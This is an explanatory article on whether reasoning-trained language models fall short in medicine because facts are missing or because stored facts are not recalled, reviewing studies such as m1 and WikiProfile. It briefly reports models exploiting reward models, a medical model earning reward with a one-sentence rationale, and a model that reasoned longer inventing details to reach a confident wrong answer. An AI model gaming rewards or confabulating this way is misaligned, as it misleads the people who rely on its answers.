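# Domain Knowledge as a Limit on Reasoning-Trained Language Models

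## How reasoning models are trained and where their facts come from

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It draws each token from probabilities that it computes using its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning on mathematics and computer code, and scores in both subjects have risen steeply. Researchers disagree about how far the gains extend to medicine, law and the sciences, where the answer usually depends on facts not given in the question.

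Take an exam question. A 67-year-old man with a cancer of the bladder (transitional cell carcinoma) had his first course of chemotherapy a week ago, and for two days he has had a ringing in his ear. A hearing test finds a sensorineural loss of 45 decibels. By what mechanism does the drug behind his symptoms produce its *beneficial* effect? The options are inhibition of the proteasome, hyperstabilization of microtubules, generation of free radicals and cross-linking of DNA. (The version in *FairMedQA* (2025), a benchmark for bias in medical models, adds social details about the patient, which make no difference to the answer.)

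The correct answer, cross-linking of DNA, depends on a chain of three facts: doctors often treat this cancer with cisplatin, cisplatin can damage hearing, and cisplatin works by cross-linking DNA. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions* (2024) reproduces a run in which a system with access to medical documents looks these up one at a time. Its first query, about the chemotherapy drug's mechanism, fails because the system has not yet identified the drug. The system finds the mechanism only after a later query identifies cisplatin as the drug that causes hearing loss.

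Suppose a model picks hyperstabilization of microtubules, which *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the way taxanes such as paclitaxel work. The model may not have known that cisplatin can cause hearing loss, settled on a taxane, and reasoned correctly from there. Or suppose it writes that the drug is cisplatin and that cisplatin harms the ear, but then answers "free radicals". In that case it recalled the side effect but reached the wrong conclusion, perhaps because it explained the damage to the ear when the question was about the tumour.

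A reasoning-trained model can get a question in medicine, law or science wrong because it lacks a fact or because its reasoning is faulty. Both count as a wrong answer, but they need different fixes. How often does each occur, and what would work for each?

### Where the facts enter

Most of a model's facts come from pretraining, in which developers run text through the model and adjust its weights to make each next token more probable given the ones before it. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* reports that DeepSeek-V3, whose pretrained base also underlies the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. None of that text is labeled as fact, but a model can't keep predicting the words that follow "cisplatin is known to cause" unless its weights encode the association, so it learns facts as a by-product of prediction. Developers can add knowledge of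 a particular field through continued pretraining, which resumes the same next-token training on text from that field, such as medical textbooks.

A newly pretrained model continues documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to answer by training it on example answers, which raises the probability of each token in them. When the examples are reasoning written by a stronger model, called the teacher, the procedure is distillation. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes several smaller reasoning models made from DeepSeek-R1 this way. SFT can in principle teach facts, with or without distillation, since training on an example that contains "cisplatin cross-links DNA" makes the model more likely to produce those words. A distilled model may therefore learn some of its teacher's knowledge along with its way of reasoning,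 which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers. The model produces its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer used to be a reward model, a second network that imitates human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, replaced that network with a program that checks the answer, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program gives 10 points for a correct answer and none otherwise. The training set held about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems, and half were instructions that a program can check the model has followed.

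One complete answer that the model samples during this training, reasoning included, is a rollout. To turn scores into a change in the weights, many developers use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor needed a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer ought to score. GRPO samples a group of *G* rollouts on the same question and uses their average instead. The advantage of rollout *i*, in its simplest form, is its own reward minus the group's mean:

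$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Ma and Hewitt (2026) use exactly this method in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. Guo and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model samples 16 rollouts on the bladder question and four are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean reward is 0.25, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct rollouts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. A cap on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting from a reference model limit the changes. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards gives rare successes extra weight. A correct rollout's advantage is then about 1.7 when four of the sixteen are right,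 and nearly 4 when it is the only one. When none is right, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question.

In the basic version of this procedure, which gives each rollout a single score at the end, every token in a rollout shares the same advantage. If a rollout misstates a side effect but still reaches the correct multiple-choice answer, training reinforces the misstatement along with everything else. The model also trains on text it generated itself, so it receives little outside information beyond the score.

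Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 sampled answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Each answer received one score for correctness and another for format. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes such feedback as weak but scalable compared with the richer labels used in supervised fine-tuning, and lists the question of when right-or-wrong rewards are statistically sufficient as an open problem.

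Reasoning training can greatly improve a model's mathematics. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. *Tulu 3* reports a smaller gain for its 8-billion-parameter model, from 84.3% to 87.6% on school mathematics. The same model's score on PopQA, a test of facts about lesser-known people and things, went from 29.3% to 29.1%. That change may well be noise, but it gives no sign that the model learned new facts, and the developers were not training it to.

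### Why mathematics and code came first

Guo and colleagues trained their model on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer could check. For mathematics problems with a definite result, they had the model put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and compared it with the key. For code, they ran the program against test cases. They avoided using reward models for these tasks, because they had seen that models can learn to exploit a reward model over long training. They know of no equally dependable check for writing, and consider reinforcement learning on such tasks an unsolved problem.

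The other reason is that some problems leave out facts the solver needs. One of the problems that Guo and colleagues reproduce asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The problem gives all of its own details, so the solver needs only algebra, which the model has seen many times in pretraining. The bladder question doesn't name the drug, and the solver can't work it out from the wording alone, however carefully it reads.

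Medical multiple-choice exams can be graded automatically, since a program can compare the chosen letter with an answer key. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025) apply RLVR to medical questions on that basis in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*. The check is loose, though. They show a model whose entire reasoning about a man with itchy, watery eyes was one sentence naming the eye drops it then chose. With four options, blind guessing also earns the reward a quarter of the time. The remaining difference from competition algebra is that medical questions require outside facts.

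### Stored, recalled or looked up

Parametric knowledge is the factual information a model holds in its weights, as opposed to facts in the prompt or facts it finds by search. A model uses parametric knowledge if it answers "Canberra" when the prompt contains only the question "What is the capital of Australia?" This is a closed-book test. The test is open-book if the prompt also includes an encyclopedia article on Australia, or if developers have trained the model to run searches while it reasons.

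A model's closed-book score can change for reasons other than which facts are in its weights. Guo and colleagues report scores on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, for several versions of their model built from the same pretrained base. R1-Zero, which skipped supervised fine-tuning, got 30.3% right. A version fine-tuned on a few thousand conversational examples got 17.8%, and reinforcement learning on reasoning problems then raised that version's score to 28.2%. Most of the facts probably stayed in the weights while the model's way of answering changed, since a few thousand examples are unlikely to have erased so many facts and practice at reasoning is unlikely to have restored them.

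*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between encoding a fact and recalling it with the rock band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model *encodes* this fact if it can complete it in a setting like the text it learned from, for example by supplying "the Boardwalk" when shown the Wikipedia passage that leads up to the club's name. It *recalls* the fact if it can produce it in answer to a question, without that passage. Some models can say where Oasis first played but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. In the medical example, a model might correctly finish a textbook paragraph on the harms of cisplatin but fail to name the drug when given only a patient with ringing ears.

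Calderon and colleagues measure this by sampling eight answers to each question and counting the question as passed if more than half of the gradable answers are right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, both of which supply the original passage. It counts as known only if the model passes all four plain questions about it, two in each direction. The threshold for encoded is therefore much lower than the threshold for known, and this choice accounts for some of the difference between the two totals.

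Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model answers each of ten questions four times and gets at least one right answer on six of them, its pass@4 is 60%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. When pass@k is much higher than pass@1, the model can reach the right answer but seldom does. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tracks pass@k from 1 to 256 on factual questions with free-form answers. On multiple-choice questions, pass@k quickly becomes uninformative as *k* grows, because random guessing among four options gives a pass@16 of 99%.

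### The benchmarks

Ten sets of test questions recur in this literature.

| Benchmark | What it asks | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Questions from medical licensing exams | Multiple choice |
| MedMCQA | Questions from Indian medical entrance exams | Multiple choice |
| MedXpertQA | Harder medical questions at the level of a specialist | Multiple choice |
| GPQA | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, written to resist a web search | Multiple choice |
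| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional subjects, with up to ten options | Multiple choice |
| LabBench | Practical tasks in biology research, such as reading figures and DNA sequences | Multiple choice |
| LegalBench | A collection of legal reasoning tasks | Mostly short labels |
| TriviaQA | Trivia on history, science, entertainment and more | Short free answer |
| Natural Questions | Real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia | Short free answer |
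| SimpleQA | Difficult questions about single facts | Short free answer |

TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA test factual knowledge directly, but they differ greatly in difficulty. Before Yang and colleagues applied their own reinforcement learning to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored about 64% on TriviaQA, 30% on Natural Questions and 5% on SimpleQA.

Researchers disagree on what the other benchmarks measure. *Tulu 3* classifies GPQA and MMLU-Pro as "knowledge recall", while Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, describe GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, as a benchmark of graduate-level scientific reasoning. An organic chemistry question may well require both recall and reasoning, so a higher GPQA score alone does not show which improved. Hu and colleagues also cite a score of around 93% on GPQA Diamond for the strongest version of GPT-5.2, which leaves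 little room for improvement. Their own experiments, however, use much smaller models, as do those of Yang and colleagues.

The disagreement over labels reflects three explanations of what limits reasoning-trained models outside mathematics and code. The first is that the model mostly lacks the facts, and practice at reasoning cannot supply them. The second is that the model learned most of the facts in pretraining but fails to produce them when asked about them in an unfamiliar way. The third is that the reasoning itself falls short, because medicine and law require judgement about ambiguous and incomplete evidence, and mathematics and code train a different skill.

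## The view that the facts are missing

A model that never learned that cisplatin harms hearing can't discover it by reasoning longer about a patient with ringing ears. On this view, most of the errors that reasoning-trained models make in medicine come from missing facts like this one. If so, longer reasoning should raise a model's score up to a point, after which only more knowledge should raise it further.

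Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report roughly this pattern in *m1*. They tested whether test-time scaling, which raises accuracy without retraining by letting a model write more reasoning or sample more answers, works in medicine as it had in mathematics. They concluded that it helps up to a point, then stops helping because the model lacks medical knowledge.

### The m1 experiments

Huang and colleagues began with 196,157 questions from public datasets, 93% of them from MedMCQA. They gave every question to two of Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. They threw out any question that either model got right, which left 37,816. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each, and the researchers kept the examples whose answer matched the key. After they removed duplicates and overlaps with their test sets, 23,493 remained.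 From these they drew a set of 1,000, spread across medical specialties and source datasets.

They fine-tuned the 7B model on the 1,000 examples and, separately, on all 23,000 or so, but fine-tuned the 32B model only on the 1,000. All the training was distillation, with no reinforcement learning.

At test time they varied the thinking budget, the number of tokens a model can use for reasoning before it has to answer, from 128 to 8,192. Accuracy rose with the budget on all the medical tests, but levelled off at about 4,000 tokens and sometimes fell after that.

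A model often stops reasoning before it reaches its budget. To keep it going, Huang and colleagues used budget forcing, a technique from an earlier model, s1. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains that the software suppresses the marker that ends the reasoning and appends the word "Wait", so the model continues. The technique had improved s1's scores on reasoning-heavy tasks. In medicine it made little difference, and in some cases the extra reasoning led the model to abandon a correct answer.

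One failure illustrates Huang and colleagues' explanation. The question depends on knowing that the anterior ethmoidal artery, a small vessel that supplies part of the nose, belongs to the internal carotid artery, not the external one. The 7B model trained on 1,000 examples lacked this fact. It wrote the longest reasoning of the three models and got the answer wrong. The 7B model trained on 23,000 examples and the 32B model had the fact and answered correctly after fairly brief reasoning. The extra reasoning didn't help the first model, since a solver can't work out from general principles which trunk an artery branches from. In another example, the model failed to correct a mistaken fact even after several rounds of "Wait".

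Giving a model more examples or more parameters raised its scores. The table also includes the unmodified Qwen2.5 models for comparison. The average covers ten medical test scores, including MedXpertQA.

| Model | Medical reasoning examples | Average accuracy (%) | MedXpertQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 51.28 | 12.15 |
| m1, 7B | 1,000 | 57.76 | 16.29 |
| m1, 7B | 23,000 | 60.32 | 19.81 |
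| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 60.65 | 13.87 |
| m1, 32B | 1,000 | 68.24 | 25.53 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | none | 60.12 | 14.91 |

Training a 7B model on 23,000 examples instead of 1,000 raises its average by 2.56 points. Using a 32B model with the same 1,000 examples raises the average by 10.48. Huang and colleagues attribute both gains to knowledge, since a larger model holds more from pretraining and a larger training set supplies more. The gain from data is small enough to treat with some care, because about a point can come from the conditions of the run. What appears to be the same 1,000-example recipe has a different average, 56.55, in a separate comparison of data selection methods.

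### Why more thinking can't supply a fact

The broader evidence for this view comes from plain factual questions. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 reasoning models three closed-book tests, including SimpleQA. For most of the models, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. The reasoning of OpenAI's o4-mini grew more than eightfold in length, but its accuracy barely changed. Two Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA as their reasoning budgets rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mainly because they often couldn't finish their reasoning on the smaller budgets. Doubling the budget to 2,048 tokens brought no further improvement.

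Longer reasoning made some models more likely to guess. The share of SimpleQA questions that GPT-5 mini got wrong rose by over 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. When gpt-oss-20b, another OpenAI model, ran at higher reasoning effort, 95% of its new errors on SimpleQA were on questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. In one trace, it starts with "maybe in 2005", invents supporting details, and ends fairly confident in a wrong date.

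Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Take a fact that nobody could infer from the question, such as a stranger's birthday. Longer reasoning only processes what the trained model already contains, so it can't add information about the answer. The standard way to write this is the data-processing inequality. For a given question, let *A* be the correct answer, *W* the model's weights and *Y* everything the model writes. Then

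$$I(A;Y) \le I(A;W)$$

where *I* stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The model produces *Y* from its weights, the question and some random sampling. Whatever *Y* reveals about the birthday must therefore have come from the weights.

I think of two limits on how far this carries into medicine, and both matter.

The inequality limits what a model could output given everything in its weights, and a model may fall well short of that limit. If the weights hold a fact that the model doesn't produce straight away, longer reasoning can still retrieve it. The argument is also limited to facts that nobody could infer. Much of medicine is more connected than a list of birthdays, and a doctor can often predict a side effect from a drug's mechanism. Multiple-choice questions also let the solver rule options out.

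### Whether a plateau means missing facts

The levelling-off in *m1* fits the view, but accuracy also levels off on tasks that don't call for specialist knowledge. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports flat accuracy from 256 thinking tokens upward on GSM8K and MATH-500, two sets of mathematics problems. In *SubTokenTest* (2026), which tests whether models can work with the characters inside a token, accuracy rises from 256 to 512 tokens, holds steady from 1,024 to 2,048, and then falls. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer.

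The training data may also partly explain the 4,000-token mark. Most of the worked examples in *m1* are about 1,000 tokens long, and few are much longer than 3,000, while the examples used for s1 range from about 2,500 to over 15,000. A model trained only on short reasoning may be bad at using a large token budget.

*Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies for Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2026), from Yonsei University, is the closest to a replication. The researchers retested m1 alongside newer open models, including Qwen3 and gpt-oss, with budgets of up to 8,192 tokens. Models without reasoning training stopped improving early because they rarely wrote more than 1,000 tokens, even when allowed more. Most reasoning models gained little or nothing from larger budgets on PubMedQA, the easiest test. On MedXpertQA, the hardest question-answering test, the stronger reasoning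 models, including the 32B m1 model, kept improving as the budget grew.

This is hard to reconcile with the missing-facts view for two reasons. PubMedQA supplies a research abstract with every question, so missing facts can hardly explain a plateau there. MedXpertQA asks for specialist knowledge, so missing facts should limit models soonest on that benchmark, but longer reasoning helped most there. Part of that gain may come from letting models finish their reasoning, because the software cuts it off at the limit and forces an answer.

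The Yonsei team's results with "Wait" split the same way. On PubMedQA, the 7B m1 model became less accurate with more rounds of "Wait", even though the right answer appeared in its drafts more often. On MedXpertQA, the same model did best when it used its whole budget on rounds of "Wait".

*Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning* (2025) tested the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families on 15 medical datasets and fitted a logarithmic curve to the results. On such a curve, each doubling of the thinking budget adds about the same gain, so returns shrink but don't stop. Thinking improved the smaller models' accuracy by 15–20% and the larger models' by 5–10%. If missing facts limited the benefit of thinking, the smaller models should have gained less. However, the larger models started from higher scores, which left them less room to improve.

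Other recent results do show a plateau. *MedPsy* (2026) presents a medical model with 4 billion parameters that keeps 96.6% of its unrestricted score when limited to 300 thinking tokens. Even with that limit, it scores 4.92 points higher than the model it was trained from does with no limit. Training produced a gain that extra thinking did not, as the missing-facts view predicts, but the training could have improved the model's reasoning as well as its knowledge.

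*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tested a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at three levels of effort on 148 cases involving patients' electronic records. The model used 72% more computation at the highest level than at the lowest, but its verdicts were no better. The benchmark's developers suspect that the model has trouble retrieving the right information and telling the possible verdicts apart. They don't attribute the result to missing medical facts.

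*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* found that GPT-5.2's Thinking mode beat its Instant mode by only a small margin on postgraduate questions in internal medicine. It cites a wider gap for GPT-5, which scored 96.5% with Thinking and 88.5% with Instant on radiology questions that require applying clinical guidelines. These comparisons have only two settings, so they can't show where accuracy plateaus, but they suggest that how much thinking helps depends heavily on the kind of question.

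So the plateau persists in 2026 on easier medical questions, and at least one frontier model shows it on harder casework. But the strongest open reasoning models keep improving past 4,000 tokens on the questions that demand the most knowledge, so 4,000 tokens is not a general ceiling.

### What the larger model had more of

Without the plateau, the argument depends on the gain from model size. A 32B model very likely holds more medical facts than a 7B one, but it also tends to follow a long argument better, so Huang and colleagues changed both when they changed model size.

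Their own table gives some reason to doubt that facts were the main shortage on MedXpertQA. Without further training, the Qwen2.5 models score 12.15% at 7B, 13.87% at 32B and 14.91% at 72B. Each question has ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. A tenfold increase in size raised the score by less than 3 points, and the 72B model scored lower than the 7B model trained on 1,000 reasoning examples. Asking the large models to think step by step barely changed their scores.

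Training on the same 1,000 examples raised the 32B model's score from 13.87% to 25.53%. So few examples can't have taught it much specialist medicine, so it probably already had much of the knowledge behind the extra correct answers but hadn't been using it. Defenders of the missing-facts view can point out that the 7B model gained only about 4 points from identical training, as expected if it knew fewer facts, and that the 32B model still got three-quarters of the questions wrong. Both points are fair, but a bigger model might also learn more about reasoning from the same examples.

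The extra training data raises a similar problem. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for questions that both Qwen models had failed, so the 23,000 examples contain facts as well as demonstrations of how to use them. Because m1 learned by imitation alone, its results provide little direct evidence about models trained with reinforcement learning. The nearest comparison in the paper is HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model trained with both methods on 40,000 problems. Its 7B version averages 57.48%, slightly below either 7B version of m1, but the projects differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

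Comparing models by medical training gives somewhat better evidence for this view than comparing them by size. *From Small to Large* (2026) tests current models on four medical benchmarks. MedGemma 27B, a version of Google's Gemma with additional medical training, beats two larger general-purpose models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. MedGemma 4B, the smallest model in the comparison, beats three of the five small models from other developers. Size alone can't explain these results, but more medical knowledge or more practice with medical questions could.

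### Reading the failures

The claim that facts are missing ultimately rests on how Huang and colleagues interpret individual failures, which can be hard to diagnose. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) examines 200 MedMCQA questions on which a medical model did worse when it reasoned first. One question was which drug treats acute gout. Answering directly, the model correctly chose colchicine. When it reasoned first, it again identified colchicine as the treatment for an acute attack, but was then sidetracked by irrelevant side effects. On another question, it correctly named the vagus as the longest cranial nerve when answering directly, but when it reasoned first, it began to compare the total length of each nerve's branches. The model could produce the relevant fact in both cases.

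The cases in *m1* where "Wait" overturned a correct answer may be similar. Huang and colleagues blame them on false knowledge that the model retrieved during its second attempt. But the first answer was right, so unless it was a lucky guess, the model also had some access to the true fact.

Even the artery example allows another reading. The 7B model that failed and the one that succeeded started from the same Qwen2.5 weights. The additional examples may have taught the second model where the anterior ethmoidal artery comes from, or they may have made it better at recalling something it had learned in pretraining. Its reasoning looks the same either way. One way to find out would be to adapt the completion test that Calderon and colleagues apply to Wikipedia passages, by giving the first model an anatomy text that stops just before naming the artery's origin and checking whether it fills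 in "internal carotid".

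## The view that the facts are stored but not recalled

A model that gets an artery's origin wrong may still be able to complete a textbook sentence about it. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models this way on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest models could complete nearly all the facts but often failed to answer plain questions about them. If medicine is similar, a model that misses the bladder question has probably learned the facts it needs, and training it on more medical text would do little good.

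### One fact and ten questions

Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the work of building the benchmark, WikiProfile. Starting from 10,000 Wikipedia pages, it picked out statements whose last part was hard to guess but had only one correct completion. It then wrote questions about each statement and searched the web for rival answers. If any question about a fact was ambiguous, the fact was dropped. About 2,200 of 5,000 candidates remained, and the researchers removed another 43 by hand.

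One of the facts, from the article on the Scottish band Love and Money, is that three former members of Friends Again formed the band with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The ten questions about this fact follow.

| What it tests | Questions | What the model sees | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 1 | The start of the article, cut off after "along with bassist" | Bobby Paterson |
| Encoding | 1 | The same text, ending in a question about the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
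| Recall, direct | 2 | Only a question: which bassist formed Love and Money with three members of Friends Again? | Bobby Paterson |
| Recall, reverse | 2 | Only a question: which band did Bobby Paterson form with them? | Love and Money |
| Recognition | 4 | Each of the four recall questions, with four options | The matching option |

Let *g(q)* be the share of a model's eight answers to question *q* that are correct, not counting any too vague to mark. With *E* for the two encoding questions about a fact and *Q* for the four recall questions, the two standards are

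$$\text{encoded: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for some } q \in E \qquad\quad \text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q$$

The researchers ran every test with and without thinking, which they define as any reasoning a model writes before its answer. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 have no special training for this, so the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. Only the runs without thinking were used to judge whether a model had encoded a fact, because a model that thinks might work out a fact it never stored. The tests produced about 4.5 million answers.

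Suppose a model can complete the passage about Love and Money. If it also passes all four recall questions without thinking first, the fact's profile is *direct recall*. If it passes them only after thinking, the profile is *recall with thinking*, and if it fails even then, the profile is *recall failure*. If the model can neither complete the passage nor answer the questions, the profile is *encoding failure*. Occasionally a model can't complete the passage but passes the recall questions after thinking. The researchers call this *inference without encoding*, since the model presumably guessed the answer or pieced it together from other facts.

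### What the models had stored

These are the results for seven of the models, as percentages of all the facts.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
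| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encodes 95%. Calderon and colleagues report that these two models encode but fail to recall 26–34% of all the facts without thinking, and 11–12% even with thinking. The 26% for Gemini 3 Pro consists of 10.9% that it fails to recall even with thinking and 14.9% that it recalls only with thinking. With encoding failures included, Gemini 3 Pro misses 12.5% of the facts when it thinks and GPT-5 misses 16.2%. Recall failures make up 87% of these misses for Gemini 3 Pro and 75% for GPT-5.

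Thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts that a reasoning-trained model encodes but can't recall directly. GPT-5 is near the top of that range, recovering 21.5 of 33.7 points. For facts that a model doesn't encode, Calderon and colleagues put the recovery rate at 5–15% in their August 2026 summary. The paper also gives 5–20%, which fits its own table better, since GPT-5 mini reaches 19%. The strongest models have very few unencoded facts. Gemini 3 Pro has about 40, so its rate depends on about half a dozen facts.

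In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures drop from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while recall failures rise from 13% to about 32%. The researchers conclude that size improves what a model stores more than what it can access. But a model can only fail to recall facts it has stored, so storing more facts leaves more room for recall failures. As a share of the facts each model encodes, direct recall also improves greatly with size, from 6% in the 1B model to 24% in the 4B, 37% in the 12B and 47% in the 27B.

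These figures also make the disagreement with Huang and colleagues look smaller. If Gemma is representative, a model as small as their 7B one lacks a large share of even Wikipedia's facts, so it may not have stored the origin of the ethmoidal artery. A frontier model that makes the same mistake is more likely to have stored the fact but failed to recall it.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

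Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. It directly recalls 84.6% of the popular facts it encodes, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Recall is therefore this model's larger problem with rare facts, whereas earlier researchers had mostly blamed a lack of capacity to store them. Thinking helps most where recall is weakest, and it narrows the recall gap between popular and rare facts from 21 points to 12.5.

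Recall also depends on the direction of the question. Without thinking, GPT-5 passes the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes and the reverse questions for 74%. Twelve of the 13 models show such a gap, which researchers call the reversal curse. Thinking cuts GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2. Rewording a question without changing its direction made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests.

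In multiple choice, the reversed questions are no harder than the direct ones, and for nine models they are easier. The researchers take this as a sign that the models hold the association in both directions but can't produce the answer in one of them. A simpler possibility is that the options turn the reversed question back into a direct one. When "Love and Money" is among the options, the model can recall who played bass in that band, which would require the association in only one direction.

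The rule that a model must pass all four questions also makes recall look worse. GPT-5 fails to recall about 35% of its encoded facts directly under that rule, but only 17% if only the two direct questions count. So roughly half of its apparent recall failures are facts it can produce when the question follows the order of the article. The stricter rule is reasonable in medicine, because a textbook entry usually goes from the drug to its side effects, while a patient arrives with the side effects.

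### Whether Wikipedia can stand in for medicine

One objection is that Calderon and colleagues tested Wikipedia facts rather than specialist ones. Developers almost certainly train language models on Wikipedia and probably favour it, and the researchers chose it partly because they wanted facts that models were likely to have encoded. An encoding rate of 95–98% on such facts is weak evidence that a model has encoded a dosing table in a hospital guideline, which it may have seen once or never. Even the rare facts in WikiProfile come from Wikipedia. The researchers warn that the results may not carry over to other texts, though they designed their procedure so that others could run it on specialist ones.

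Some of the completions may also have been guesses. The passage before the missing words averages 116 words and can narrow the answer considerably. If a passage describes a rock band starting out in Manchester, a model that knows the city's music clubs might guess the Boardwalk without having stored where Oasis first played. The pipeline was meant to screen out guessable answers, and "Bobby Paterson" would be very hard to guess. The smallest Gemma model passes an encoding test for only 14% of the facts, so a weak model can guess few of them. But a frontier model has much more background knowledge to guess from, and WikiProfile has no control for that, such as passages about events after the model's training ended.

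Some of the 95–98% that the researchers counted as stored could therefore be facts the models inferred. If so, the true share of missing facts is higher and the share of recall failures is lower.

### Why thinking helps with a one-step fact

Naming a bassist doesn't require reasoning, so it's odd that thinking helps. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make a model's eight answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. It might let the model infer the fact from other facts. Or it might help the model recall a fact it has stored.

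Thinking made the models trained to reason more accurate and more consistent. More variety can't explain this, because it can't make a model right nearly every time, as these models were. In three of the four Gemma models, which had only the step-by-step prompt, thinking raised the chance of at least one correct answer but made consistently correct answers rarer. It is harder to rule out that the models inferred the answers instead of recalling them, but the researchers think this is unlikely because the facts take only one step and thinking helped far more with encoded facts than with others. The contrast with Gemma suggests that training a model to reason may itself improve recall, though the models differ in many other ways.

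In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked at the process more closely, using models whose reasoning can be turned on or off. The weights are the same in both settings, so any difference must come from the reasoning. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on 1,000 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from simple templates, and sampled up to 100 answers to each question.

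Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, nearly doubling it in some cases, and the gap often widened as *k* grew. Reasoning therefore seems to help the models recall facts that they almost never produce otherwise. If it only raised the probability of answers that were already fairly likely, the gap should close with more samples, because a model without reasoning would eventually produce the same answers. This is consistent with the information limit that Zhao and colleagues rely on, since the facts were already in the weights.

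Their experiments, in which more reasoning rarely helped on SimpleQA, mostly varied the length of the reasoning, while the Google team compared reasoning with none at all. The two findings are compatible if a little reasoning makes stored facts easier to recall and much longer reasoning doesn't help further.

To sum up a whole pass@k curve in one number, Gekhman and colleagues average the relative gain from reasoning over all values of *k*, with more weight on the larger ones:

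$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k \cdot \dfrac{\text{pass@}k_{\text{on}} - \text{pass@}k_{\text{off}}}{\text{pass@}k_{\text{off}}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k}$$

Weaker models gain more by this measure. About 90% of the SimpleQA questions need only a single step, and the gains were no larger on questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps than on the rest. Few questions had those labels, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that reasoning helps here by breaking up complicated questions.

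### Filler text and related facts

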